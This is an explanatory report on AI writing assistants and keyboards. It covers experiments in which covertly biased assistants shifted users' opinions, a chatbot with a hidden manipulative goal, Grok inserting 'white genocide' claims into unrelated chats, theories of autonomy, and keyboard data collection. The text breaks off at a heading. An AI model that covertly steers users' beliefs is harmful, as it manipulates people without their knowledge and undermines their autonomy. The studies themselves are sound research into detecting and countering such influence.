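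*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of researchers' native languages in the abstracts of their English papers and found them weaker in papers from after large language models became available. When a model rewrote the abstracts, the traces faded much more. The paper treats that larger drop as an upper limit on the tools' effect, because not all researchers use them and those who do probably don't have them rewrite everything. The change over time could also have other causes, such as authors reading so much AI text that they write more like it unaided. Abstracts are also formal and polished, so the finding may not apply to casual writing such as texts to family.

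## Do suggestions change what people believe?

People who write about a public issue with a biased writing assistant tend to move toward its side. In the main experiments, their survey answers afterwards shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and most of them didn't notice. The researchers had deliberately biased those assistants, which suggested whole sentences. A phone keyboard that offers one word at a time probably has much less effect on opinions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

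### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, run on OpenAI's early large language model GPT-3, that suggested a sentence or two whenever they paused. A hidden instruction told the model to explain either why social media is good for society or, for about half of these people, why it is bad.

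People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste seems to explain only part of this. The researchers scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good). The assistant moved the score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. A shift of 0.20 is still clear, and four minutes is plenty of time to write the required five sentences without help.

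People can write posts they don't agree with, so the survey they took afterwards is better evidence of what they believe. In the survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The assistants moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which researchers usually consider a small effect. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so few can have been trying to please the researchers.

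Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because stating a view beforehand can commit people to it. The assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

### Standardized tests, fracking and the death penalty

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

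In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. One group wrote unaided. Another saw completions of about 24 words from a model that the researchers had told to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

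People who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), than those who wrote unaided. That is as if about half of them had moved a full step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have differed from the rest. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that also happened here, the people who accepted none probably started out further from the assistant's view, and their true shift was larger than it looks.

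The second experiment recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote, which the 2023 study had not done. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote unaided, and others had an assistant that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued with the argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved toward its side, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not change.

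Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 study, only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, told Science News that this is "the subtlest of manipulations", though whether unnoticed influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

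### Why warnings didn't help

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones protect people against misinformation. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a warning that removed most of the shift.

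A likely reason is that a writer can't tell from a general warning which sentence to distrust. The argument about cruel and unusual punishment is respectable and widely held. The assistant was biased because it kept offering arguments for one side, which a writer can't see in any single suggestion. By the time the later message appeared, the writer had already finished an essay full of reasons that felt like their own.

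Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, told Dolan that people may need to see a warning when the suggestion appears. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some saw labels in the conversation that named the manipulative tactic in a message and the goal it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no labels.

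The same approach would be harder to use with a writing assistant. The chatbot relied on tactics that software can flag, such as flattery or false scarcity, while a one-sided completion may contain only a fair argument. A company that had biased its own assistant would also have no reason to label the results. Someone else would have to write the labels, or the assistant would have to show an opposing argument next to its own.

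### Coming to believe what one has written

The researchers' proposed explanation is that people adopt views they have put into their own writing. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three versions of it:

- Writers may notice that their essay conflicts with their opinion and adjust the opinion to remove the discomfort. Psychologists call this discomfort *cognitive dissonance*.
- Writers without a firm opinion may infer one from what they wrote, as if they were reading someone else's essay.
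- Writing about one side's arguments may bring those arguments to mind more easily when the survey question comes.

Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1950s by asking people to write essays against their own views. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a classic version in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who wrote an essay arguing for higher tuition fees moved toward that position more than students who wrote a neutral essay.

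The original experiment had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect for those who felt free to refuse the task. Dissonance theory predicts that this freedom will matter, because people who had no choice can blame the instructions for what they wrote. In the replication, stressing the writers' freedom to refuse made no significant difference. So writing an argument seems to shift opinions a little, but dissonance may not be the reason.

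The experiments with writing assistants only partly fit this explanation. It can explain why suggestions during writing had more influence than a list read beforehand. But the list also differed in that people read it once, whereas the suggestions kept arriving when a writer paused to think. Williams-Ceci and colleagues seem to have grown more cautious about the cause. In the preprint's abstract, they attributed part of the influence to people putting biased views into their own writing. In the published abstract, which the research blog beSpacific reprinted, they concluded only that easier access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence.

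The people who accepted no suggestions are another difficulty, because they can't have come to believe sentences they never added to their essays. But they could have written the assistant's ideas in their own words.

### Responding instead of starting

Bhat and colleagues found signs in their interviews and writing logs that suggestions change what people believe. Based on the interviews, they describe a process they call *reactive writing*. A suggestion appears while the writer is still thinking and takes over their attention. The writer then asks "do I agree with this?" instead of "what do I think?", and keeps the suggestion if it seems acceptable. The writer then adds examples from their own life, which makes the idea feel like theirs.

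One participant said of the first step, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". A third would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. After a few sentences, two participants trusted it so much that they pressed Tab before reading to the end. Others resisted, but the assistant still influenced their essays, which they spent arguing against points it had raised.

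The logs show the same pattern on a larger scale. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connections across the world. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that it appeared in the essay. When the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, which suggests that judging suggestions took up much of the time they saved.

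These logs come from the 2023 experiment, so they help explain its result but don't independently confirm it. Some of the link between suggestions and topics also arises because an assistant continues what the writer has started, so someone already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. The difference between the critical and favourable groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

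According to Science News, Naaman turns to AI for help only after writing down some thoughts unaided. Bhat and colleagues suggest that designers could show inline completions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put suggestions that might change the argument in a sidebar.

### Would an ordinary assistant do this?

In all these experiments the researchers told the assistant which side to take. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3's completions began to support the participant's view when the participant argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues added a second hidden instruction, just before the writer's latest sentence, to keep the assistant on its assigned side. An assistant without such instructions may therefore reinforce its users' opinions more often than it changes them. Bhat and colleagues point out that models described as neutral still have political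 and moral leanings, and that any assistant must offer some arguments rather than others.

A company could also bias its product, deliberately or by mistake. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. People noticed because the subject was out of place. One-sided completions about a subject the writer has chosen would be much harder to spot.

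Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it, to test how much hidden persuasion changes opinions in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Opinions moved by 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.49 of a point, close to the shift Williams-Ceci and colleagues found.

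The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of that group never saw it mention basic income. A writing assistant doesn't need to raise a subject, because its user has already picked one. But it can only shift opinions on an issue when people write about that issue, and most emails and texts are about other things.

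Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can be enough to flip an election. Velez and colleagues treated their basic income question as a ballot measure and found that the open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points. At that rate, an assistant would have to reach roughly 95,000 voters to change 20,000 votes. They estimated that the eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed the vote by one point, which could be due to chance. At that rate, the assistant would have to reach two million voters. Opinions about a candidate may also be harder to change than opinions about a policy few people have thought about.

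The new opinion would also have to last until election day. Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues measured opinions only shortly after people had written. The closest evidence on duration comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues. People discussed social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10. If opinions formed while writing fade at a similar rate, more than half of the shift would remain after three weeks, but nobody has tested this.

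No outside team appears to have repeated the experiments on writing assistants or published a detailed criticism of them. Four of the six researchers on the 2026 experiments also worked on the 2023 study. The finding has held across several topics and three generations of OpenAI's models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but a team that used different software and asked the questions differently could still get a different result.

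### Single words on a phone

A one-word suggestion can express an opinion but can't give a reason for it. After "the death penalty is", a keyboard might suggest "wrong" or "necessary", and someone who hadn't decided how to finish the sentence could tap either. The writers in these experiments, however, seem to have taken reasons and topics, as well as conclusions, from the suggestions.

The 2023 study suggests that the length of a suggestion matters. When the assistant suggested a complete sentence, 86% of its suggestions supported the side the researchers wanted. When it finished a sentence the participant had begun, only 62% did, because the participant's words limited what could sensibly follow. A keyboard that predicts one word at a time is even more constrained. Nothing makes it favour the same side throughout a message either, since it suggests whatever is most probable after the latest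 few words.

Baumler and Daumé found that single-word suggestions changed the gender of some characters in people's stories. They note earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed. They also cite evidence that implicit biases are hard to change for long, even when people see examples that contradict them. Tapping "she" for a doctor in one story is therefore unlikely to change what the writer assumes about doctors.

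Many phones now have both single-word suggestions and a writing assistant that can draft a whole answer. Someone who taps single words to answer a friend's question about fracking still has to work out what to say. If they ask the assistant to draft the answer, they may read its arguments before forming their own, much like the people in the 2026 experiments. The risk to a writer's opinions therefore depends less on the device than on whether the software or the writer comes up with the argument first.

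## When does an automatic change to someone's text reduce their autonomy?

An automatic change reduces a writer's autonomy when it puts something in their text or their thinking that they would reject if they knew how it got there. Changing a friend's name usually reduces autonomy in this way, but correcting "teh" doesn't. Philosophers disagree about the harder cases, where the writer approves of the result but the software helped to produce that approval.

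The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* defines autonomy as the capacity of people to examine their basic desires and values, revise them when there is reason to, and act on the ones they endorse. Few text messages involve anyone's basic values, but the same idea applies on a smaller scale to whether people endorse the words they send.

### Approving on reflection

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also wish not to be moved by the craving. If the craving moves them anyway, they take the drug against their will. Another addict, whose craving is just as strong but who is glad to have it, takes the drug freely. Frankfurt thought people act freely when they side with the desire that moves them, even if they couldn't have resisted it.

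By this standard, a writer doesn't need to choose every letter. Someone who notices that the software changed "teh" to "the" and is glad of it has lost no autonomy.

Frankfurt also distinguished the freedom to do what one wants from the freedom to have the desires one wants. A keyboard that replaces "Cathal" with "Catholic" stops the writer from doing what they want without changing what they want. A suggestion that leads someone to write "man" instead of "hitter" may change what they want to write. When a keyboard withholds a phrase, it at first just makes the phrase harder to write, but a writer who tires of the extra effort may settle for a phrase the keyboard will supply and come to prefer it. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that has narrowed to fit what is available, and people are usually unaware of forming one.

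*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) discusses a well-known objection to such theories. If a desire is a person's own because a higher desire approves of it, then something must make the higher desire their own too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series by committing firmly to one of their desires. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin looks instead at how the approval came about. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) explains that Dworkin requires people to identify with their desires and values after critical reflection, and that no outside influence may have made this process "alien to the individual". Vice argues that someone could meet both conditions and still lack autonomy.

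The two answers differ on opinions picked up from a writing assistant. Most people who wrote with a deliberately one-sided assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, so by Frankfurt's test they seem to have written freely. By Dworkin's test they may not have, because the assistant supplied many of the arguments they were reflecting on. But teachers and newspapers supply arguments too, and Dworkin's condition doesn't specify which sources count as alien.

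### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is hidden. Someone can persuade by openly offering reasons or incentives, or coerce by leaving only one acceptable option. In both cases, the target knows what is happening and makes the decision. Manipulators influence the decision without the target's knowledge.

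Susser and colleagues compare two groups of friends. One group parades martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. The other wants that person to stay sober and quietly posts articles about alcohol and weight gain where they will see them. Susser and colleagues argue that only the second group is manipulating anyone, even though its aim is better. By this reasoning, a company that secretly steered people's writing couldn't excuse it by showing that the writing improved.

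An influence can be open even if people don't know every detail of it. It is enough, for example, that smokers understand roughly why a cigarette pack carries a graphic warning. But they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the warnings so that people would switch from smoking to drinking. An underlined correction easily meets this standard. An unmarked correction of a single keystroke probably does too, since most people know that phone software predicts which key they meant to press.

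Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone means to hide it and it affects the target's decision. Changing "Cathal" to "Catholic" isn't manipulation, because nobody intends the error, however much it upsets the people concerned. Since it is hard to establish that an influence affected a decision, the article mostly discusses *manipulative practices*, which a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The experiments on opinions give good reason to expect manipulation from a one-sided writing assistant. A company that secretly built one would therefore be engaging in a manipulative practice, even if nobody could identify a user whose mind had changed.

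### Borrowed language

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, people have traditionally associated autonomy with independence. In a 2026 essay that Stuff South Africa republished from The Conversation, an English professor at the University of Pittsburgh doubts that writers were ever independent. The professor argues that they have always had help from teachers, friends and favourite novelists, and draw on countless sources absorbed over a lifetime. Susser and colleagues partly agree, calling the person free of all influence a fiction and quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life".

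If everyone borrows their language, getting a word from a keyboard is not much of a problem in itself. It matters more who sets the norm and how uniform language becomes. The professor's example is soft drinks, which some Americans call "soda" and others "pop" or "coke". Software that doesn't know which word a writer uses will choose "soda", because that word is the most common in the training data. Parents, neighbours and television also influence what people call a soft drink, but they don't all push toward the same word.

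A community can lose something when its language becomes more uniform, even if no individual writer loses control. The professor notes that American regional accents were already fading because of migration, the growth of cities and mass media. Few people would say that someone is less autonomous because their accent is weaker than their grandparents'.

People who talk to each other change each other's speech, but a writer who rejects the suggestion "soda" changes at most their own keyboard. Higgs and colleagues want the communities affected by predictive text to help design it. They propose custom keyboards that counteract the usual suggestions if companies refuse, but admit these would be expensive to build and maintain.

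### Delegating the spelling

A simpler defence of these tools is that people choose to use them. A manager who has an assistant type a letter doesn't lose autonomy, because the manager chose to delegate the typing.

For *Interpassivity instead of interactivity* (2024), a team led by Cheng Chen ran three focus groups on features such as autocorrect, drew up 66 possible reasons for liking them, and surveyed 498 people. The answers fell into three groups: convenience, control, and the feature's ability to learn about its user. Participants wanted control from every kind of feature. In Penn State's account of the study, the researchers add that people tend to complain when a feature gets too much in the way of using the device smoothly.

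So people can enjoy having software act for them and still expect to be in charge. But the survey measured what people like about these features, and people can like a feature without knowing everything it does.

Someone who asks an assistant to fix spelling accepts that it will sometimes make mistakes. If about one correction in 14 is wrong, as in the 2020 copying experiment, a writer who knows this could sensibly accept it for the sake of the other 13. But asking for spelling corrections doesn't give the assistant permission to decide which political phrases are too awkward to type.

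The defence is also weaker when people never made a choice. Higgs and colleagues describe predictive text as an *intervention*, a term that health researchers use for a programme meant to change what people do. Phones turn it on by default, and there is little public evidence on how many people leave it on or use the suggestions. Someone who switches auto-correction off, dislikes typing without it and switches it back on has clearly chosen it, but someone who has never opened the settings may not have thought about it. Being able to switch a feature off also doesn't help writers avoid an effect they don't know about.

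### Four cases

The table shows whether each account would treat a change as a loss of autonomy.

| Change | Approval on reflection | Hidden influence | Borrowed language | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teh" becomes "the" | No | No | No | No |
| "Cathal" becomes "Catholic" | Yes | No | Yes, if the keyboard favours some groups' names | Yes, if it keeps happening |
| The keyboard never offers "United Ireland" | Depends on whether the writer would accept the rule | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
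| A writer adopts an opinion from a completed sentence | No for Frankfurt, possibly for Dworkin | Only if someone meant to hide the influence | Yes, if many people get the same push | Yes, if they wanted help only with wording |

On all four accounts, correcting a typo is acceptable, but for different reasons: the writer approves of the change, nobody has interfered with a decision, the writer shares the spelling standard, and the writer gave the software this job.

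Manipulation can't be the only threat to autonomy, because nobody meant any harm when the name was changed. The message still didn't express what its sender intended. Delegating corrections to the phone can excuse this error once, but not when the phone makes it every time.

With "United Ireland", the writer sees no change to approve, so the question is whether they would approve of the rule. Someone who writes about Irish unity would probably reject it. People also tend to assume that a keyboard suggests whatever they are most likely to want. Apple's undisclosed gray list makes that assumption false, much as the secret motive did in the cigarette example. Calling the list manipulative would still require showing that Apple meant to conceal its influence and that a reasonable person should expect the list to change what people write. A writer who types the phrase letter by letter has made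 their own decision, but they haven't delegated the choice of phrases to Apple, because they don't know that Apple is making it.

The accounts disagree most about cases where users adopt an opinion from suggested text. Suppose two assistants suggest identical one-sided sentences, one because its maker secretly wanted to win votes and the other because of an accident in its training data. Their users' opinions shift by the same amount, but Susser and colleagues would call only the first case manipulation. This distinction makes sense for deciding how much to blame the company, but it is less helpful to the users, who have the same new opinion for the same reasons either way.

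In the experiments, warning people about a biased writing assistant did not protect them from its influence. This also raises a problem for Susser and colleagues' argument that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they can weigh that fact like any other reason. A defender could reply that the warnings were too general, so the influence stayed hidden where it mattered. If so, a company can't make a biased assistant acceptable by putting a notice in its settings.

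### What makes a change acceptable

When software replaces a word, the writer most needs to notice the change, so they can undo it and restore exactly what they wrote. Undo does little against suggestions that steer what people write, so writers are better protected if they see a suggestion after drafting their own sentence and can compare the two.

A writer can't notice or undo a missing suggestion, so their autonomy depends on understanding how the feature works. By the cigarette-pack standard, writers wouldn't need to see Apple's whole list, only to know that it exists and roughly what it is for.

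Whether the software treats millions of people alike also matters, but the accounts disagree about how. Susser and colleagues worry more about an influence the more precisely it targets one person's weaknesses, while the Pittsburgh professor worries that everyone gets the same words. A personal model eases the professor's worry because it learns that a writer says "pop", but it also holds more of the information a manipulator would need.

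For single words the personal model is clearly better, since a word like "pop" leaves little to exploit. But when a tool drafts arguments, giving everyone the same model has an advantage that neither account mentions, because outsiders can check it. Kauffman could decode and publish Apple's list because other iPhones use the same one. If each user's assistant were biased in a different way, based on that person's messages, no single test could reveal it.

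### Do trivial changes add up?

Most automatic changes are too small to matter on their own. Whether they add up to a serious loss of autonomy depends largely on whether they push the text in the same direction.

Wrong corrections scattered across unrelated words are small annoyances that don't change the writer's language, even after a year. If the same number of corrections all change one friend's name, the writer may start using a nickname to avoid them, which is a greater loss.

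Small effects on individual writers can also add up. In the invented baseball example, each writer who accepted "man" could honestly approve of it, even though the captions as a whole became more alike. Asking writers one at a time whether they approve would not reveal this similarity, however many were asked.

A defender of the tools can reply that language has always changed through millions of small choices, and that nobody consented to the overall result then either. This is a good reply for single words, but it is weaker when a few companies control the tools driving the change and hold most of the data that would show its size. The people who accepted "man" had no way of knowing about the overall effect, so accepting the word doesn't count as approving that effect. The effect therefore harms the group, and harms its members mainly because they had no say in it.

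The same thing can happen within one text. A person might accept fifty rewordings in a family letter, each an improvement, and find that the letter no longer sounds like them. They can still start again if they reread the whole letter and remember how they usually write.

### What writers say about their own voice

An author chooses the words of a text and also answers for them. The students whose phones put slang into emails to their employers had to explain words they hadn't chosen. With a writing assistant, the sender may approve every word and still not feel like the author.

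*Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a large language model. Their trust in the model generally rose during the session, while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. Those who lost confidence were more likely to edit passively and felt less like the text's author. Those whose confidence recovered spent more of their time reviewing, and felt more like the author than those who lost confidence but less than those whose confidence stayed stable. The study covered only a single session and can't show whether lost confidence made people passive or passive editing lowered their confidence.

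In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (Yin, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a short opinion piece about smartphones using one of three versions of an AI editor, then tried the other two on shorter pieces. One version made suggestions only when the writer pressed a button. Another made them unasked while the person was writing. The third did the same, but with a visible cursor that moved through the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter.

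Many participants welcomed unrequested suggestions when they were short of ideas, and said that comments had opened up new directions. Others worried about losing their own voice. One described the suggestions as "putting words into my mouth", and another expected their train of thought to change to fit the editor's comments. Often the same person held both views. One participant wanted help with brainstorming, but said that once they were writing down their own ideas they "just want it to stay quiet".

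These are fears and preferences, so they don't show that anyone's voice changed. They do suggest that the same suggestion can support a writer's autonomy at one moment and intrude on it at another. It gives a person with no plan an option they can take or leave, but it makes a person halfway through a thought stop and judge someone else's. There is little about this difference in timing in any of the four accounts, and software that has access only to the text can't easily tell which state the writer is in. One participant complained that the software suggested things they were about to write anyway.

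Before building the editor, Yin and colleagues had eight fellow researchers act as the editor on an essay. Most left suggestions instead of changing the text directly, because they thought it impolite to encroach on someone else's writing. Auto-correction routinely makes the direct changes that these editors avoided. Few people would want to approve every fix to "teh", but being asked first would be welcome for names and for any change that affects the meaning.

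The moving cursor made the editor's work easier to follow. On a questionnaire about how well the software communicated as a partner, the version with the cursor averaged 77.4, and the version with unasked suggestions and no cursor averaged 64.7. Only 16 people rated each version, so the difference could be chance. But the cursor also made several participants feel watched, and one found the sense that someone else was reading their text "a bit eerie". Another pointed out that the version without a cursor must also have been reading the whole text.

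## Who can read what is typed on a keyboard?

A keyboard handles every word before any other app does, so its maker could read everything a person types with it. In practice, that depends on whether the keyboard sends text off the phone. Google, Apple and Microsoft say their keyboards keep ordinary typing on the phone by default, while Samsung's policy is less clear. Many Chinese keyboards send typed text to a server. In 2024, researchers showed that most of those they tested protected the text so poorly that strangers on the network could read it too.

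There are three risks to typed text. An eavesdropper, such as another user of the same Wi-Fi network, may intercept it on its way to a server. The keyboard's vendor may misuse or leak the text that reaches its server. A government may force the vendor to hand the text over. Good encryption between the phone and the server prevents only the first.

### From the key press to the server

Suppose someone types "I'll bring the soup" in a messaging app that uses end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and receiver's devices can undo. The keyboard, a separate program, receives each touch, works out the words and inserts them into the app's text field. It may also store some of them in its personal model. The app encrypts the message only when the writer sends it, so the keyboard handles the text unencrypted.

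End-to-end encryption protects a message from the messaging company but not from the keyboard, which handles the words before they are encrypted. If the keyboard sends typed text to its maker, that company receives the words too. A keyboard that sends text during typing can even pass on words that the writer deletes before sending the message.

A keyboard can also read some text that nobody typed on it. Apple's *App Extension Programming Guide* explains that a keyboard from another company can request the text near the cursor from the iPhone. That could include a pasted address or a sentence typed earlier on a different keyboard.

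Password fields get more protection. When someone taps one, the iPhone temporarily replaces any third-party keyboard with Apple's own. Developers of banking or medical apps can also refuse third-party keyboards altogether. Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard learns nothing from password fields, but Microsoft explains that the app or website has to mark them as password fields. If the user taps "show password", the mark disappears and SwiftKey may learn the password. It may also learn a password that the user sends in a text message or an email, and then suggest it.

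### What the phone lets a keyboard do

By default, a third-party keyboard on an iPhone can't use the network. According to Apple's *Supporting extensions in iOS, iPadOS, macOS, and visionOS*, the system also blocks other ways of getting typed text off the phone. The developer can request full access, shown to users as "Allow Full Access", and the user decides whether to grant it.

With Full Access, a keyboard can send keystrokes to its developer's server. It can also ask to use the phone's location and contacts. Apple tells developers not to store keystrokes for longer than the service requires. Once the text is on a developer's server, though, the user depends on the developer to obey.

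Refusing Full Access makes little difference to ordinary typing. The keyboard can still correct and suggest words, and Apple's system gives it a list of common words, names from the user's contacts and the user's text shortcuts. It loses features that need a server or its companion app, such as more powerful prediction and copying learned words to another device. AI features are affected most. In Auri's *AI Keyboard Privacy on iOS*, the maker of one AI keyboard says its users lose six writing tools, dictation, keyboards for languages other than English, and a link to the Apple Watch.

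SecuRing's *Third-party iPhone keyboards vs your iOS application security* warns that a malicious keyboard could trick people into granting Full Access, and that flaws in iOS have sometimes let keyboards obtain it without asking. Even so, when an iPhone user refuses Full Access, iOS limits what the keyboard can do, so the user isn't relying only on the vendor's promise.

Android gives users much less control. It warns anyone installing a keyboard that it "may be able to collect all the text you type". The warning is the same whether the keyboard sends everything to a server or sends nothing, so it doesn't help users choose between keyboards. Android also grants keyboards permission to access the internet automatically, and ordinary users have no switch to turn it off. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, has such a switch, though an app without network access can sometimes still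 send data out through another app.

Someone who keeps the keyboard that came with the phone doesn't face these choices, but has to rely on what the phone's maker says about it.

### What four companies say they collect

The table summarises the companies' own accounts of their keyboards.

| Keyboard | Typed words | Sent in ordinary use | Sent if the user chooses or uses a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
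| Gboard | Stay on the phone, except searches | Usage statistics; what the keyboard learns through federated learning | Voice for transcription; donated recordings |
| Apple's keyboard | Predictive text works on the phone | Nothing listed for plain typing | Some dictation; some AI requests; device analytics |
| SwiftKey | Stay on the phone without an account | Usage counts; crash reports | Backup of the personal model; typing data to improve the product |
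| Samsung Keyboard | Samsung "collects" them when predictive text is on | Device and usage information | Voice recordings |

Google says that Gboard doesn't send it passwords, chats or saved words. Searches made from the keyboard do go to Google so that it can return results. By default, Gboard also takes part in federated learning, which sends Google model updates based on what people type, but not the text itself. This doesn't rule out recovering the text from the updates.

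The app store's data declaration for Gboard, copied in MixRank's *Gboard*, lists installed apps and "other user-generated content" among the data collected. The second category is broad enough to cover notes, but the declaration doesn't explain what Gboard collects under it. Google's support page doesn't mention the writing tools, so it doesn't explain what happens to a paragraph that someone asks Gboard to rewrite.

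Dictated speech is often shared more widely than typed text. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* explains that people can choose to donate snippets of their dictation, usually up to 15 seconds long. Google keeps them for up to 18 months, and human reviewers may listen to them. On the iPhone, Keyboard Settings shows whether dictation stays on the device. If it doesn't, the speech goes to Apple, which says it stores the audio only with the user's agreement.

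Apple does keep other records of dictation, however. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, lists the type of request, whether it succeeded and, if the user allows it, the phone's approximate location. Apple may keep these records for up to two years under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. To help recognise speech, the phone may also send names from the user's contacts and relationships such as "my dad".

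Apple says that predictive text runs on the device. Its newer AI features, which can rewrite or proofread a message, sometimes need a larger model on Apple's servers. Apple says that these servers, called Private Cloud Compute, delete the text after answering and that its staff can't read it. Apple records only details such as the size of the request and the time it took. Outside experts can inspect the servers' software, so users don't have to rely only on Apple's claims.

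When someone uses Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard without an account, Microsoft receives figures such as how many characters they have typed, but not the words. If a user with an account turns on Backup & Sync, Microsoft stores their personal model on its servers. Microsoft describes this data as fragments about which words a person uses and how likely they are to type them together. Even these fragments could reveal the name of a partner or an illness. According to Windows Central's *Swiftkey will soon require a Microsoft account*, Microsoft planned to move the data to OneDrive, its general file storage service.

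A company can copy data between devices without being able to read it. Apple uses end-to-end encryption to sync what Siri has learned about a user. Microsoft says its servers process the SwiftKey data to keep predictions consistent, so Microsoft can presumably read it.

Samsung's policy is the hardest to interpret. Samsung (2025) says it collects "the words that you type" when predictive text is on, and that it may sync them through the user's account. But PhoneArena's *Samsung no longer syncing keyboard data between Galaxy devices* reports that Samsung stopped this syncing and deleted the stored data. Samsung may be using "collects" for words that never leave the phone, or it may be reserving the right to sync them.

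In 2023 researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, monitored the network traffic of Samsung's keyboard. They didn't see it contact a cloud server when it was set to any language other than pinyin, but on a phone made for China they could read everything they had typed in pinyin.

### Why Chinese keyboards send text to a server

No keyboard has room for tens of thousands of Chinese characters, and about three-quarters of people typing in mainland China enter the sounds in pinyin instead. Many characters share the same sound, so the software has to work out which ones the writer means. It has to convert every word, whereas an English keyboard can leave a correctly typed word alone.

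A phone can do this by itself, but the longer the string of syllables, the more a powerful model helps. Vendors therefore offer *cloud-based keyboards*, which send what people type to a server for better predictions. The apps usually ask users before turning this feature on.

Citizen Lab researchers tested keyboards from nine vendors for *The Not-So-Silent Type* (2024): Baidu, Honor, Huawei, iFlytek, OPPO, Samsung, Tencent, Vivo and Xiaomi. They turned on the cloud features, examined the apps' code and recorded their network traffic. They then tried to recover their own typing from the recordings, and succeeded with at least one app from every vendor except Huawei.

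In several tests, the researchers typed "nihaocanyoureadthis", which starts with the pinyin for "hello". Many of the decoded messages contained both the typed text and the name of the app being used. An eavesdropper would therefore have known, for example, that someone was writing a text message and what it said.

### How the encryption failed

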